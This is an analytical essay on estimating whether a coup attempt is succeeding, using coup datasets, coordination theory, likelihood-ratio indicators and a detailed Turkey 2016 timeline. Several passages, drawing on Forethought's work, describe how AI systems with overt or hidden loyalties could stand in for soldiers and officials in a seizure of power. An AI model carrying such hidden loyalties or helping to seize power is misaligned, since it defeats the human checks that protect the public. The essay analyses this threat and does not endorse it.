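# How to tell whether an AI-enabled attempt to seize power is succeeding

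## What counts as an attempt, as success and as an indicator

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting leadership. Officers, officials, journalists and foreign governments must judge within hours, with little evidence, who is winning, and their judgments affect the result. A garrison commander who decides that the plotters have won will probably stop resisting them, which helps them win. Advanced artificial intelligence could make it harder to judge who is winning. Much of the evidence in a coup is what people do, such as whether a battalion stays in barracks or a minister turns up to work for the new rulers, and AI systems might one day do those people's work.

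Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, arrived at the definition above after comparing 14 earlier datasets. The target must be the chief executive, so a revolt by Nepalese police over bad rations is only a mutiny. The perpetrators must come from inside the state, so Iran in 1953 counts, because Iranians carried out the overthrow with the CIA's help, but the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin in 1979 does not. The act must be illegal, though it need not be violent. It must also be overt. The definition excludes plots and rumours partly because governments invent plots to justify repression.

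Powell and Thyne also leave out self-coups, in which a leader who came to office legally tries to take or keep power by illegal means. Political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, count 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945. Over half of such attempts target the courts or the legislature, and around 40% aim to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. Chin and Wright do not count the extension of term limits that Bolivia's president Evo Morales secured in 2017 with the courts' approval. They judged that it may have harmed democracy but was not a coup, because the procedure was constitutional.

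An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which AI systems do work that would otherwise need the cooperation of many people. The term describes a means, so it can overlap with either of the other two, and a general or a sitting president could attempt one. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) lists the heads of leading AI companies among the likeliest perpetrators, but coup datasets would never record them because they hold no state office. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. The paper argues that AI systems could remove that dependence if they are openly loyal to one person, if they have hidden loyalties, or if only a few people control the most capable systems.

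No known attempt to seize a state has depended on advanced AI. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the capabilities it had in mind were far beyond the systems of the time, though AI has advanced a good deal since. All success rates and tested signs of success come from coups that humans carried out, so applying any of them to an AI-enabled coup requires a further argument.

### Taking power and keeping it

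Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators "seize and hold power for at least seven days". (The current wording on Powell's site adds "or their agents", which covers plotters who rule through a front man.) By this rule the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed, since the plotters sidelined Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne admit that the one-week threshold, which most earlier scholars also used, is "somewhat arbitrary". They considered counting a coup as successful if it installs a government of the conspirators' choosing. This rule has a better theoretical basis, but they rejected it because nobody can reliably establish what conspirators wanted. For example, the officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005 later held elections and barred members of the military from standing.

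The political scientist Naunihal Singh uses a slightly stricter test, quoted in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016). The attempt must displace the government for at least a week, and the new government must be "substantively different".

The one-week threshold may be arbitrary, but it lets an observer replace the vague question of whether an attempt is working with one that has a definite answer on a definite date, which is whether these people will still hold power in seven days. It doesn't settle whether they will hold it in a year. Taking power requires control of a few people and places for a short time, but keeping it has so far required the continued cooperation of officials, workers and soldiers, any of whom can withdraw it. Forethought argues that advanced AI would also weaken this later check, since a new ruler could use it to replace strikers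 and eventually even the supporters who put him in office. If so, holding power for seven days would predict a good deal more about the following years than it does now.

Self-coups need a different test because the leader already holds office. A reasonable one is whether the illegal measure still stands a week later. President Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law in South Korea in December 2024 lasted a few hours, so it failed. President Kais Saied of Tunisia dismissed parliament in July 2021 and was still in power more than three years later, when Chin and Wright wrote.

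### Battle, election or coordination game

Scholars disagree about what decides the outcome of an attempt once it has begun, and where an observer should look depends on which account is right. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reviews Singh's work and describes three accounts.

The idea that a coup is a battle is most closely associated with the strategist Edward Luttwak, whose handbook *Coup d'État* was published in 1968 and revised in 2016. On this view, plotters need superiority only at a handful of points for a few hours, not over the whole army. In *Why the coup was doomed from the start*, a column on the failed Turkish coup of July 2016, Luttwak argued that a small force can suffice if it has detained the uncooperative chiefs, because early success brings others in. He thought the Turkish attempt failed because the president stayed free and mobile forces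 outside the plot could still intervene. DW's *Coup failure* adds that the plotters had a huge advantage in firepower and that the president escaped an airborne team "with minutes to spare". If a few minutes separated failure from success, the result can be explained without a theory of popularity or expectations.

An observer who takes this view tracks where the leader and senior commanders are, where uncommitted armour and aircraft are positioned near the capital, and who controls the palace, the headquarters and the airport. The main objection, from Singh, is that both sides in a coup hold back from using the force they have because they belong to the same country and hope to govern it. The side that sees it is losing usually surrenders or runs. In Moscow in 1991, the junta had far more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters but lost.

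Other writers treat a coup as an election with a very small electorate. Orbach quotes a historian who called the plot of 20 July 1944 against Hitler "the last ballot in Nazi Germany", held among the generals, almost all of whom voted for Hitler. The strongest version of this view holds that soldiers' convictions limit which orders they will obey and even what they will believe. Both sides in July 1944 assumed that the troops would not follow the conspirators while Hitler lived. After the radio announced that he had survived, the conspirators kept assuring their colleagues that the whole army was with them, but they no longer sounded credible. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and for some hours the army leadership seemed divided, with the rebels' sympathisers better placed. Then the emperor ordered the generals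 to put the revolt down, which decided the outcome because the country regarded him as divine.

On the election account, the indicators to watch are the plotters' stated cause and how soldiers receive it, the size and allegiance of crowds, and above all any statement by a figure whose authority soldiers accept. Singh's interviews with officers who took part on both sides of Ghana's coups are evidence against this account, because most of them told him that their politics had little to do with which side they chose. Orbach replies that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana and that his sample begins in 1950, so it leaves out the German and Japanese cases where ideology mattered most.

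Singh starts with a single officer, who has to pick a side and whose first concern is to avoid a civil war or a fight between comrades (his description is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups*, 2019). In *Seizing Power*, which draws on 300 hours of interviews and a dataset of 471 attempts, Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game. Each person in such a game has an incentive to do what the others do, and so acts on his beliefs about them, according to the definition quoted in a review at Good Authority. Each officer joins the side he expects to win, so the plotters can prevail even if they are unpopular and outnumbered, provided that enough officers expect them to.

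A little algebra shows how this relates to the election account. Let *p* be an officer's estimate of the chance that the plotters win. Let *s* be the difference, to him, between ending on the winning side and ending on the losing side, and let *d* be the value he puts on standing by the government whatever happens. Backing the plotters leaves him better off by *s* with probability *p* and worse off by *s* with probability 1 − *p*, an expected gain of (2*p* − 1)*s*. He joins them if that exceeds *d*, which is to say if

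*p* > 1/2 + *d*/(2*s*).

When losers face prison or death, *s* is large, so the threshold is barely above one half and the officer follows his forecast. If *d* is a fifth of *s*, he needs *p* above 0.6. If *d* is as large as *s*, the threshold reaches 1 and no news from the capital will change what he does. Orbach's account of the German army while Hitler lived can be read this way. Singh and his critics seem to disagree mostly about how large *d* tends to be.

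### Common knowledge and early claims of victory

If expectations decide the outcome, how officers form them matters a great deal. Suppose a hundred commanders each receive a private message saying that the army has changed sides. None knows whether the others received it, so none can be confident of how they will act. If the only television channel broadcasts the same claim, each commander hears it, knows that the others heard it, and knows that they know he heard it. This is called common knowledge, and it lets people act together without consulting one another.

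Singh used the point to explain a failure in GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed*. In 2019 the Venezuelan opposition leader announced his uprising on Twitter at about five in the morning. Few officers would have been reading, and no commander wants state intelligence to see that he follows the opposition. Even a viral tweet, Singh said, reached about 2% of the population over five days, whereas a broadcast reaches the whole military at once. (That was a judgment on the social media of 2019. He had allowed three years earlier that a platform which reached very many people in a short time could do what broadcasting does.)

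This is why plotters announce victory before they have it. In a remark to the New York Times that the Kellogg Institute reproduces, Singh explained that plotters get the support they need to win by saying "We've already won", rather than by asking for it. According to Australian Outlook, he calls this "making a fact". He described the steps in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, a 2016 radio guide. Unit commanders come to believe that the junta is in charge, so they back it and suppress its opponents, which puts it in charge. Reporters can unknowingly contribute if they write that "the military" has taken over, because such a headline repeats one faction's claim to speak for the whole military.

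An observer who accepts the coordination account therefore examines how the claim was made and received, rather than the claim itself. The observer checks whether a general gave his name and showed his face, whether every garrison could have heard the statement at the same moment, whether commanders outside the plot have repeated it, and how soon the government answered. Singh thinks a general's open appearance matters because people assume he would take such a risk only if he expected to succeed. Nicolás Maduro took twelve hours to appear in 2019, and Singh thought the delay made him look weak too.

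Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, objects that plotters have held national broadcasters and still lost, as in Turkey. She also suspects that legitimacy comes first, because whether plotters can reach a microphone and be believed may depend on how the country already regards its government. This seems right but incomplete, and it need not count against coordination. In the formal model from *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, a demonstration is a public signal that helps members of the elite coordinate, and they overreact to it because it is public. The crowd can still matter to a colonel who does not care what it wants, because he knows that every other colonel has seen it.

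The same fact sometimes has opposite meanings in different accounts. Someone who thinks of a coup as a battle would take heavy fighting around a palace as a sign that the plotters have brought real force to bear and that the outcome is open. Singh takes it as a bad sign for the plotters, because strong plotters rarely have to shoot.

### Putting a number on a sign

An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely if the attempt is succeeding than if it is failing, or the reverse. Before any indicator is observed, the estimated probability of success is the base rate, which is the share of comparable past attempts that succeeded. An indicator changes that estimate through its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the attempt will succeed divided by its probability if the attempt will fail. Multiplying the odds of success by the likelihood ratio gives the new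 odds.

Powell and Thyne count 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded, so the odds of success were almost exactly 1 to 1. Suppose, using invented figures, that a serving general claims power on camera within the first hours in 60% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones. The likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3, so an observer who sees such a claim should raise the odds of success to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The absence of a claim in those hours is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 40/80 = 0.5, and it lowers the probability of success to about 33%.

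If 90% of winning plotters and 90% of losing plotters issue an anonymous statement that the coup has succeeded, the likelihood ratio is 1. An observer learns nothing from the statement about whether the coup is succeeding, even if it sways the garrisons.

The estimated chance of success depends as much on the starting odds as on the indicator. Chin and Wright report that more than four in five self-coups by elected leaders succeed, which gives starting odds of at least 4 to 1. An indicator with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise odds of 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%.

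The success rate of one half may not apply to AI-enabled attempts. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) argues that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. The success rate would then measure how much risk plotters will accept for a chance at power, and would be a poor guide to the strength of the governments they attack. If Capozza is right, the rate would not carry over to people who face different risks or rewards. Someone who expected AI systems to hide his part in a failed attempt, for example, might be willing to try at worse odds.

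### Signs that an attempt is coming

Most research on coup warning is about whether an attempt will happen, not whether it will succeed. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* divides the causes into disposition (do people with power have a motive?) and opportunity (do they control the institutions they would need?), and concludes that analysts can measure the conditions that raise the risk but cannot predict the timing. Knowing these conditions may help very little in predicting whether an attempt will succeed. By Capozza's reasoning, plotters strike sooner when a government is weak, at roughly the odds they would have accepted anyway, so weakness would raise the number of attempts but hardly change their success rate.

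Some facts are relevant to both questions. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models officers who want to join a coup only if others join, and finds that when a government has survived earlier attempts, its strength becomes common knowledge. That can deter a new attempt, and by the same logic it should make officers slower to join one that has begun.

A plot and an attempt can be hard to tell apart, even afterwards. Powell and Thyne excluded 167 events from earlier datasets because nobody had openly challenged the executive, and the Cline Center, which maintains another coup dataset, withdrew one version of its files because it had wrongly labelled a single event a conspiracy. When judging whether an attempt is succeeding, we count it as starting with the first visible move to claim power. A hidden loyalty that someone has trained into a military AI system is a sign of an attempt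 to come until the system acts on it.

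## What the records of past coup attempts show

About half of all recorded coup attempts since 1950 succeeded. Several teams have compiled lists of attempts, and they agree more on the success rate than on which events to count. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares its own list, the Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset, with five others: an updated version of Powell and Thyne's, Singh's list for *Seizing Power*, the Cline Center's, political scientist Erica De Bruin's, and Monty and Donna Marshall's. The success rates in the last column are calculated from the counts.

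| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup Agency and Mechanisms | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48.0% |
| Powell and Thyne, updated | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49.5% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 39.6% |
| Cline Center | 1946–2005 | 511 | 227 | 44.4% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 50.5% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 50.6% |

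The lists differ mainly in how many failures they include. They count between 207 and 238 successes, but between 409 and 530 attempts. A successful coup replaces the head of government, which is hard to miss, but a failed one may leave no evidence except a government statement. How long plotters must hold power to count as successful seems to matter less. Albrecht and colleagues require ten days rather than seven, because the first week is often unsettled. The success rate in their list is still within two percentage points of the rate in Powell and Thyne's.

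If the lists miss failed attempts that nobody reported, the true success rate is below one half. Powell and Thyne could find no evidence for 171 of the events in the older datasets they merged. If all 171 were real failed attempts, the success rate for 1950 to 2010 would be 227 out of 628, or 36%. That is probably too low, since some of the 171 looked like data-entry errors. The unverifiable events were more common in regions with few Western reporters, though the regional differences were small enough to be due to chance. One half is still the better starting estimate for an observer who hears about an attempt within hours, because that attempt has been reported.

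### Variation by period and country

Coup attempts have become rarer, falling from around a dozen a year in the 1970s to four or five a year after 2010, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* The success rate shows no such clear trend, but it has swung widely over short periods. Powell and Thyne found that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. Pew Research Center (2017), using a different dataset, found that a quarter of the 24 attempts between 2010 and late 2017 succeeded, compared with well over half between 1946 and 1969. Powell and Thyne's list, updated to 2023, then has about 16 further attempts and 10 successes.

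Some of this is luck. If every attempt had an even chance of succeeding, 18 attempts would produce 12 or more successes about one time in eight. Twenty-four attempts would produce six or fewer successes only about one time in ninety, so the poor record of the 2010s is harder to attribute to luck. But Pew's dataset has 328 failed attempts, many more than Powell and Thyne's, so its overall success rate is lower. An observer who replaced the long-run figure with the rate of the last few years would have been badly wrong at least twice since 2003.

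The records of single countries are even noisier. In the list updated to 2023, Argentina has 7 successes in 20 attempts (35%) and Haiti has 9 in 13 (69%), but either result could be due to chance. If every attempt had an even chance of success, a record as low as Argentina's would occur about 13% of the time, and so would one as high as Haiti's. Venezuela is a real outlier, with no successes in 13 attempts. At even odds, that would happen in only one of every 8,192 sets of 13 attempts. The counts also depend on who codes the events. Pew Research Center counts eight successful coups in Bolivia since the Second World War, while the updated list has 11, even though it starts later.

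Pooling many countries gives a firmer result. Singh found that a coup is more likely to succeed where earlier ones did. He reads this as support for the coordination account, since officers who have seen coups succeed expect the next one to succeed too. Beth Rabinowitz, in her review for The Strategy Bridge, doubts this. She argues that officers can easily blame earlier failures on incompetent leaders and would judge a respected new leader afresh. The correlation may also have a cause that has little to do with expectations. Timoneda and co-authors argue that a failed coup helps an autocrat concentrate power. If so, the next plotters face a stronger opponent. An observer can use the correlation without knowing its cause, but only to adjust the starting odds slightly.

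### The rank and position of the plotters

Who the plotters are predicts success much better than the country or the decade does. Singh sorts attempts by the rank of their leaders. Generals usually lead coups from the top, majors and colonels who directly command fighting units lead those from the middle, and captains, sergeants and enlisted soldiers lead those from the bottom. Coups from the middle and the bottom account for 197 of the 471 attempts in his data. The chance of success rises with the ringleaders' rank, as Orbach summarises the finding, and attempts by lower ranks are also more likely to turn bloody.

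Albrecht and colleagues classify plotters by political position rather than rank, because many armies have promoted so many officers that the title of general means little. They define an elite officer as a political insider, such as a chief of staff, the head of a service or a member of a ruling junta. Everyone else is a combat officer. Gamal Abdel Nasser led coups in Egypt in 1952 and 1954, both times as a colonel. The first counts as a combat-officer coup, even though a general took part, because the plotters were political outsiders. The second counts as an elite-officer coup because Nasser was by then a member of the junta. Classifying by rank and by political position often gives different results, since 49 combat-officer coups included a general and 40 elite-officer coups did not.

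Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts and combat officers in 29%. With 191 attempts by elite officers and 286 by combat officers, that comes to 146 and 83 successes, which add up to the dataset's total of 229. These counts yield a likelihood ratio directly:

- Elite officers led 146 of 229 successful attempts (63.8%) and 45 of 248 failed ones (18.1%). The likelihood ratio is 63.8/18.1, or about 3.5.
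- Combat officers led 83 of 229 successful attempts (36.2%) and 203 of 248 failed ones (81.9%). The likelihood ratio is 36.2/81.9, or about 0.44.

For an observer who starts from even odds, the probability that the coup will succeed rises to about 78% if the army's chief of staff is leading it and falls to about 31% if the leader is an unknown major. The leader's identity is a useful indicator because it is often public within hours and the estimates are based on counts of past coup attempts.

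The link between the plotters' rank and a coup's success is probably a little stronger in the data than it is in real time. Senior officers who sympathise with a coup can wait to see how it goes, and those who never committed themselves can later deny any part in it. Some failed coups may therefore look like the work of junior officers because they failed. In Tokyo in 1936, according to Orbach, the junior officers had ambivalent allies among the senior generals, who withdrew their support once the coup stalled. It is remembered as a revolt by lieutenants and captains, but generals might well have ended up at its head if it had succeeded.

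The reason rank helps is also disputed. Singh thinks a general can more easily convince other officers that the outcome is settled. Mitchell Sutton, who reviewed Singh's book for Australian Outlook, objects that the statistical case rests on only two correlates, rank and past outcomes, and that generals may simply command more force. The evidence does not separate these explanations well. De Bruin's finding that generals often take power without violence fits Singh's account, but also Sutton's, since few people resist a commander with several brigades. *The Myth of Coup-Proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coup attempts succeed more often when the central military leadership backs the plotters, but such backing supplies both credibility and troops.

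The dispute over why rank helps hardly matters for predicting an ordinary coup, but it matters a good deal for an AI-enabled one. If rank helps because it brings command of troops, a person who controlled automated forces could have that advantage without holding any rank, and his lack of support from generals would no longer be a reason to expect him to fail. If rank helps because officers believe what a general tells them, an unknown civilian would still find it hard to win over whatever human officers remained.

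### Control of the leader

Coup manuals such as Luttwak's assume that plotters need to detain the sitting leader. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) tests this assumption against 387 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 193 succeeded. Matthews used press and radio reports, biographies and histories to find out what physically happened to the leader in each attempt. A leader counts as captured if the plotters detained him at any point, even if he later escaped or they killed him. A leader they surrounded but never detained counts as free.

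Matthews then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed. The model included whether a general led the coup, whether the country was a democracy, how much the country spent per soldier, and several other conditions. With those at typical values, plotters had about an 84% chance of success if they captured the leader and about 25% if they did not. A revolution in the previous three years made success less likely.

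The starting odds of success in this sample are 193 to 194, almost exactly 1. Capturing the leader raises them to 84/16, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.3. Failing to capture him lowers them to 25.2/74.8, a likelihood ratio of about 0.34. These percentages fit a record in which plotters captured the leader in 162 attempts and won 136 of them, and failed to capture him in 225 and won 57. They would then have captured the leader in 136 of 193 successes (70%) and 26 of 194 failures (13%), and the ratio of those shares is again about 5.3. These counts are a reconstruction that treats the model's estimates for a typical coup as raw shares of all coups.

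Capturing the leader removes the top of the government's chain of command, stops the leader from rallying support, and gives the plotters evidence of success to show others. In Mali in 2020, soldiers detained President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta, who then announced his resignation on national television and asked whether he had a choice. In the Dominican Republic in 1965, most of the armed forces stayed passive after plotters arrested President Donald Reid Cabral. Even the national police, which was meant to counterbalance the army, joined the rebels or dispersed.

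The finding could be called nearly circular, since plotters can hardly hold power for seven days while the old leader is still giving orders from his palace. Matthews replies that the definition of success does not mention the leader's capture. On the reconstruction above, about three in ten successful coups never captured the leader, who may have fled, resigned or been abroad. Still, the overlap is large, and the order of events matters more than the definition. Because capture counts at any point in the attempt, some captures may have come after the garrisons had changed sides and the plotters had in effect won. Such captures would be a result of success and could not have helped anyone predict it.

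This could change an observer's estimate considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the captures in successful coups came late, while all those in failed coups came in the first hours. Early capture would then occur in 35% of successes and 13% of failures, a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 rather than 5.3. News that the leader was still free after a few hours would have a likelihood ratio of 65/87, or about 0.75, which is only weak evidence that the coup is failing. So an observer should not apply the full figures in the first hours, especially when the leader has simply not been caught yet.

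Multiplying the figures for rank (3.5) and capture (5.3) overstates a plotter's chances, because the two are not independent. The product would turn even odds into almost 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. Generals capture leaders more often than other plotters do, so part of the advantage of rank comes from capture and would be counted twice. Rank still adds something, since Matthews finds that coups led by generals do better even after the model accounts for capture. A general who holds the president probably has a chance of success between 84%, the figure for capture alone, and 95%.

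### Presidential guards and other counterweights

Leaders try to protect themselves with counterweight forces, such as presidential guards, party militias and militarised police. These forces are stationed in or near the capital, outside the regular military chain of command. De Bruin's research found that they are effective at resisting coups in progress. Matthews builds on this research by asking which of them prevent plotters from capturing the leader. He estimates that plotters capture the leader in 55.6% of attempts where there is no presidential guard and in 28.1% where there is one. When the plotters are generals, a guard lowers their estimated chance of capturing the leader from about 69% to 39%.

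Two of his cases show why the type of force protecting a leader might matter more than its size. In November 1960, rebels in Saigon took the broadcasting stations, the army headquarters and the airport, but the coup failed because President Ngo Dinh Diem's guard held the palace until two loyal divisions reached the city. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman of Bangladesh had built up a militia of 30,000 to balance his army, but he had no dedicated guard. In August 1975, two battalions under junior officers surrounded the militia's stations and killed him at his home. The coup succeeded, although the plotters' rank alone would have suggested poor odds.

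The number of counterweight forces had no clear effect on success once Matthews's model included the capture of the leader. One explanation is that counterweights work mostly by preventing capture, so they add little once the leader's fate is known. Another is that data on these forces cover fewer countries, which makes a real effect harder to detect. If the first explanation is right, the presence of a guard is most informative before anyone knows whether the leader has been captured. If a guard affects the outcome only through capture, Matthews's estimates imply that the chance of success is about 58% without a guard (0.556 × 84% + 0.444 × 25.2%) and about 42% with one. That difference is modest compared with the one capture makes.

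Matthews left out attempts that the guard helped to plan, as well as attempts made while the leader was abroad. The estimates therefore show how much difference a loyal guard makes, but an observer has to find out separately whether the guard is loyal. In Niger in 2023, after the period that Matthews studied, the presidential guard itself led the coup, according to Africa Defense Forum's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023).

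De Bruin's work on violence during coups gives a reason for caution in reading bloodshed as a sign of failure. Generals often win without firing, while coups by lower-ranking officers are more likely to turn violent and to fail. An observer who knows who leads the coup may therefore learn little more from the shooting. The shooting outside Diem's palace was different because it meant that an organised force was willing to fight for the president. An observer needs to know who is resisting and whether they are holding out.

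### Plotters choose when to strike

Every figure so far comes from attempts that somebody decided to make, and Capozza's point that plotters wait for acceptable odds can be made exact. Let *B* be what a plotter gains from success, *C* what he loses by failing, and *p* his chance of success. Striking is worthwhile if *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If a coup plotter would gain as much from success as he would lose from failure, he needs better than even odds for an attempt to be worthwhile. This may explain why the success rate of coup attempts stays close to one half across countries with very different governments.

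The explanation is too simple, because it predicts similar success rates for plotters who face similar stakes, yet elite officers win more than twice as often as combat officers. The stakes may differ, since a chief of staff already has money and influence, so he has less to gain and more to lose than a captain and should wait for better odds. If the groups' success rates were the lowest odds they would accept, 29% for combat officers and 76.4% for elite officers, then combat officers would value the prize at about 2.4 times the penalty and elite officers at about 0.3 times. These figures are rough, because an average success rate is not the same as the lowest odds a plotter would accept. Combat officers may also overrate their chances, and some plotters strike because waiting has become dangerous. Idi Amin overthrew President Milton Obote of Uganda in 1971 while Obote was trying to remove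 him from his command.

Selection can also distort the indicators. Plotters know beforehand whether the president has a guard, and those who go ahead despite one may have found a way around it. The guard would then appear less effective than it would be against plotters who hadn't planned for it. On the other hand, leaders with strong regimes may be the ones able to maintain a reliable guard, which would make guards look more effective than they are. Matthews checked for selection with a two-stage model, which first estimates whether an attempt occurs and then whether the plotters capture the leader. His main results held across nearly all of his alternative tests, which is reassuring, but such a model can correct only for the parts of the selection process it represents well.

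This problem affects surprises during the attempt less, because the plotters could not have taken them into account. If the president turns out to have slept somewhere else, or a division that had promised to stay neutral starts moving towards the capital, the odds are no longer those the plotters accepted. An observer should generally give such events more weight than long-standing facts about the country.

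Selection also helps explain why the record contains so little about rich democracies, where few people with the means to attempt a coup see any chance of success. Of the 457 attempts that Powell and Thyne recorded between 1950 and 2010, 169 were in Africa, 145 in the Americas and 12 in Europe. Four of the European attempts succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 14% to 61%. Singh's data are skewed in the same way. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, he counted at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000 in 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67% of those in Latin America. Many of the leading AI companies are in the United States, so someone might well attempt an AI-enabled coup in a rich democracy, where a starting success rate of one half has the least support.

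## Turkey 2016: control of communications

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Soon after midnight the plotters held two bridges, Istanbul's main airport and the state broadcaster, but by morning they had lost. The attempt is a good test of indicators because the plotters' own messages survive alongside the public reporting. Officers directing the attempt in Istanbul and nearby Sakarya used a WhatsApp group, and the open-source investigators at Bellingcat analysed its messages. Those sent after 22:45 have no timestamps, so Bellingcat worked out when they were sent by matching them to events in the city.

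### The night hour by hour

All times below are Turkish, and published timelines differ by several minutes or more. The officers opened their group chat at 21:15, and at 21:45 one of them reported that they had stopped traffic on the Bosphorus Bridge. The international press took more than half an hour to notice. AP's *How Turkey's failed coup unfolded, hour by hour* recounts that people on social media suspected a terrorist attack, while jets flew over Ankara and there was gunfire at army headquarters. At 22:30 an outsider could tell that soldiers were moving but not whether they were attacking the state or defending it, and so could learn little about who would win.

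At about 23:00 Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım said on live television that a group within the military was acting without authority. This ended the detection lag, which is the time between an action and when those who could respond learn of it and who is behind it, after about 75 minutes. His statement proved little, because any government would say that its attackers were a minority. The fact that he was free and on air was better evidence that the plotters were not succeeding.

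The next hour favoured the plotters. Turkish channels carried the plotters' emailed statement that the armed forces had taken over the country. DW's *Updates* (2016), a live blog, cautioned that it was unclear whether this meant all of the military or only part. Soldiers closed the airport at 23:45, according to Daily Sabah (2017). A European Union source told Reuters that the coup attempt was the work of a substantial part of the military, "not just a few colonels", and that it was hard to imagine the plotters would not prevail (*Turkey coup bid looks well planned, say EU sources*, The News Nigeria, 2016).

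At 00:13 soldiers made Tijen Karaş, a newsreader at the state broadcaster TRT, read out a declaration of martial law from a "Peace at Home Council". Thirteen minutes later the private channel CNN Türk broadcast a video call from Erdoğan to a presenter's phone, in which he told citizens to gather in squares and at airports. Koymen (2017), in *From Coups that Silence Ezan-s to Ezan-s that Silence Coups!*, recalls watching live from Texas and seeing a leader rapidly losing control. According to rumours on Twitter, Erdoğan was over Germany asking for asylum, and his office would not say where he was. He looked weak, but more importantly, the call showed that the plotters had not caught him and could not keep him off television.

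Crowds then filled the streets. The state directorate that runs Turkey's mosques told imams to recite the *sela*, a prayer that usually announces a funeral, over their loudspeakers. According to openDemocracy, preachers in many places then called on people to come out and resist. At 01:06 a newspaper published a statement in which the commander of the First Army, the plotters' superior in Istanbul, said that only a small faction was involved. Meanwhile aircraft were attacking the police headquarters in Ankara, and tanks were reportedly firing outside parliament. The evidence now suggested that the coup was failing, though someone who saw only the explosions could have thought it was succeeding.

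Much clearer evidence came at 02:00, when the commander of the special forces told NTV that the "bandits" would fail and the head of the navy said that his command was "definitely against this attempt". Both men were senior, gave their names and commanded forces of their own. Within minutes, DW relayed reports that all four parties in parliament had condemned the coup.

From 03:00 the plotters were visibly losing, though some events still looked like gains. TRT resumed normal broadcasting at 03:00 and Erdoğan landed at the airport at 03:20, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Timeline of Turkey's failed coup attempt*. Three minutes later a helicopter brought soldiers to CNN Türk's building, and they forced the channel off the air. At about the same time DW's correspondent in Istanbul judged that the coup was losing momentum, partly because the plotters had arrested no senior politicians.

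Around dawn a major told the plotters' WhatsApp group "operation aborted". More than 130 soldiers surrendered on the Bosphorus Bridge at 06:30. An hour later an email in the name of the general staff's press office still claimed that the plotters were determined to take control. False reports favoured the government too. Just before 05:00 DW relayed a claim that General Hulusi Akar, the chief of the general staff, was back in charge, but loyal forces did not free him until about 08:30.

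### Singh's advice to news audiences

A week later, Naunihal Singh told On the Media how news audiences could judge a coup. Strong plotters take the major television and radio stations and shut down those they are not using. A senior officer shows his face and gives his name. The plotters hold symbols of the state, such as the parliament building, bridges and the airport. They also use little violence, because a strong coup is quick and almost silent.

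The Turkish plotters failed the first test because they took TRT but left the private channels on air. Their messages suggest that they had no workable plan for silencing those channels. Early in the evening they seized Istanbul's disaster coordination centre, apparently hoping to cut off broadcasts from there. A colonel wrote "Privately owned TV stations must be silenced" only after Karaş had read the plotters' declaration. They raided CNN Türk three hours after Erdoğan's call.

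They also failed the second, since no officer appeared on TRT. Singh thought the statement lost its credibility because a newsreader read it. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) note in *Turkey* that the leaders of Turkey's earlier coups had identified themselves. An observer could see both failures by 00:30, an hour and a half before the two commanders spoke.

The plotters' capture of symbolic sites wrongly suggested that the coup was succeeding. The EU source cited their control of the airports and other strategic points in Istanbul as a reason to expect them to win. But plotters can take a bridge with a few tanks and some surprise, so even those who are going to lose can often do it. Holding the bridge for several hours against opposition is better evidence of strength. When Erdoğan arrived at the airport the plotters had seized, it was a sign that they were losing.

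The violence was a sign that the coup was failing, but little of it was visible at midnight. Singh recalled that Turkey's earlier coups had been bloodless, apart from about three deaths in 1960. Esen and Gumuscu count 240 dead in 2016 among civilians, police and loyal soldiers. An observer who had already taken the plotters' rank into account should give the shooting less weight.

Singh knew the outcome when he gave this advice, so Turkey is a weak test of it. But he had set out his theory in 2014, and the historical record would have supported a similar forecast. Middle East Eye's *Anatomy of a coup* describes press reports around midnight that the plotters held General Akar, the head of the army, hostage, so he was probably not leading them. Treating the plotters as combat officers puts their chance of success at about 31%, the figure for an unknown major. Erdoğan was still free after a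 few hours, which has a likelihood ratio of about 0.75 on the illustrative assumptions used earlier and lowers the chance to 25%. The plotters' rank and their failure to capture Erdoğan are overlapping evidence, so the right figure lies somewhere between 25% and 31%.

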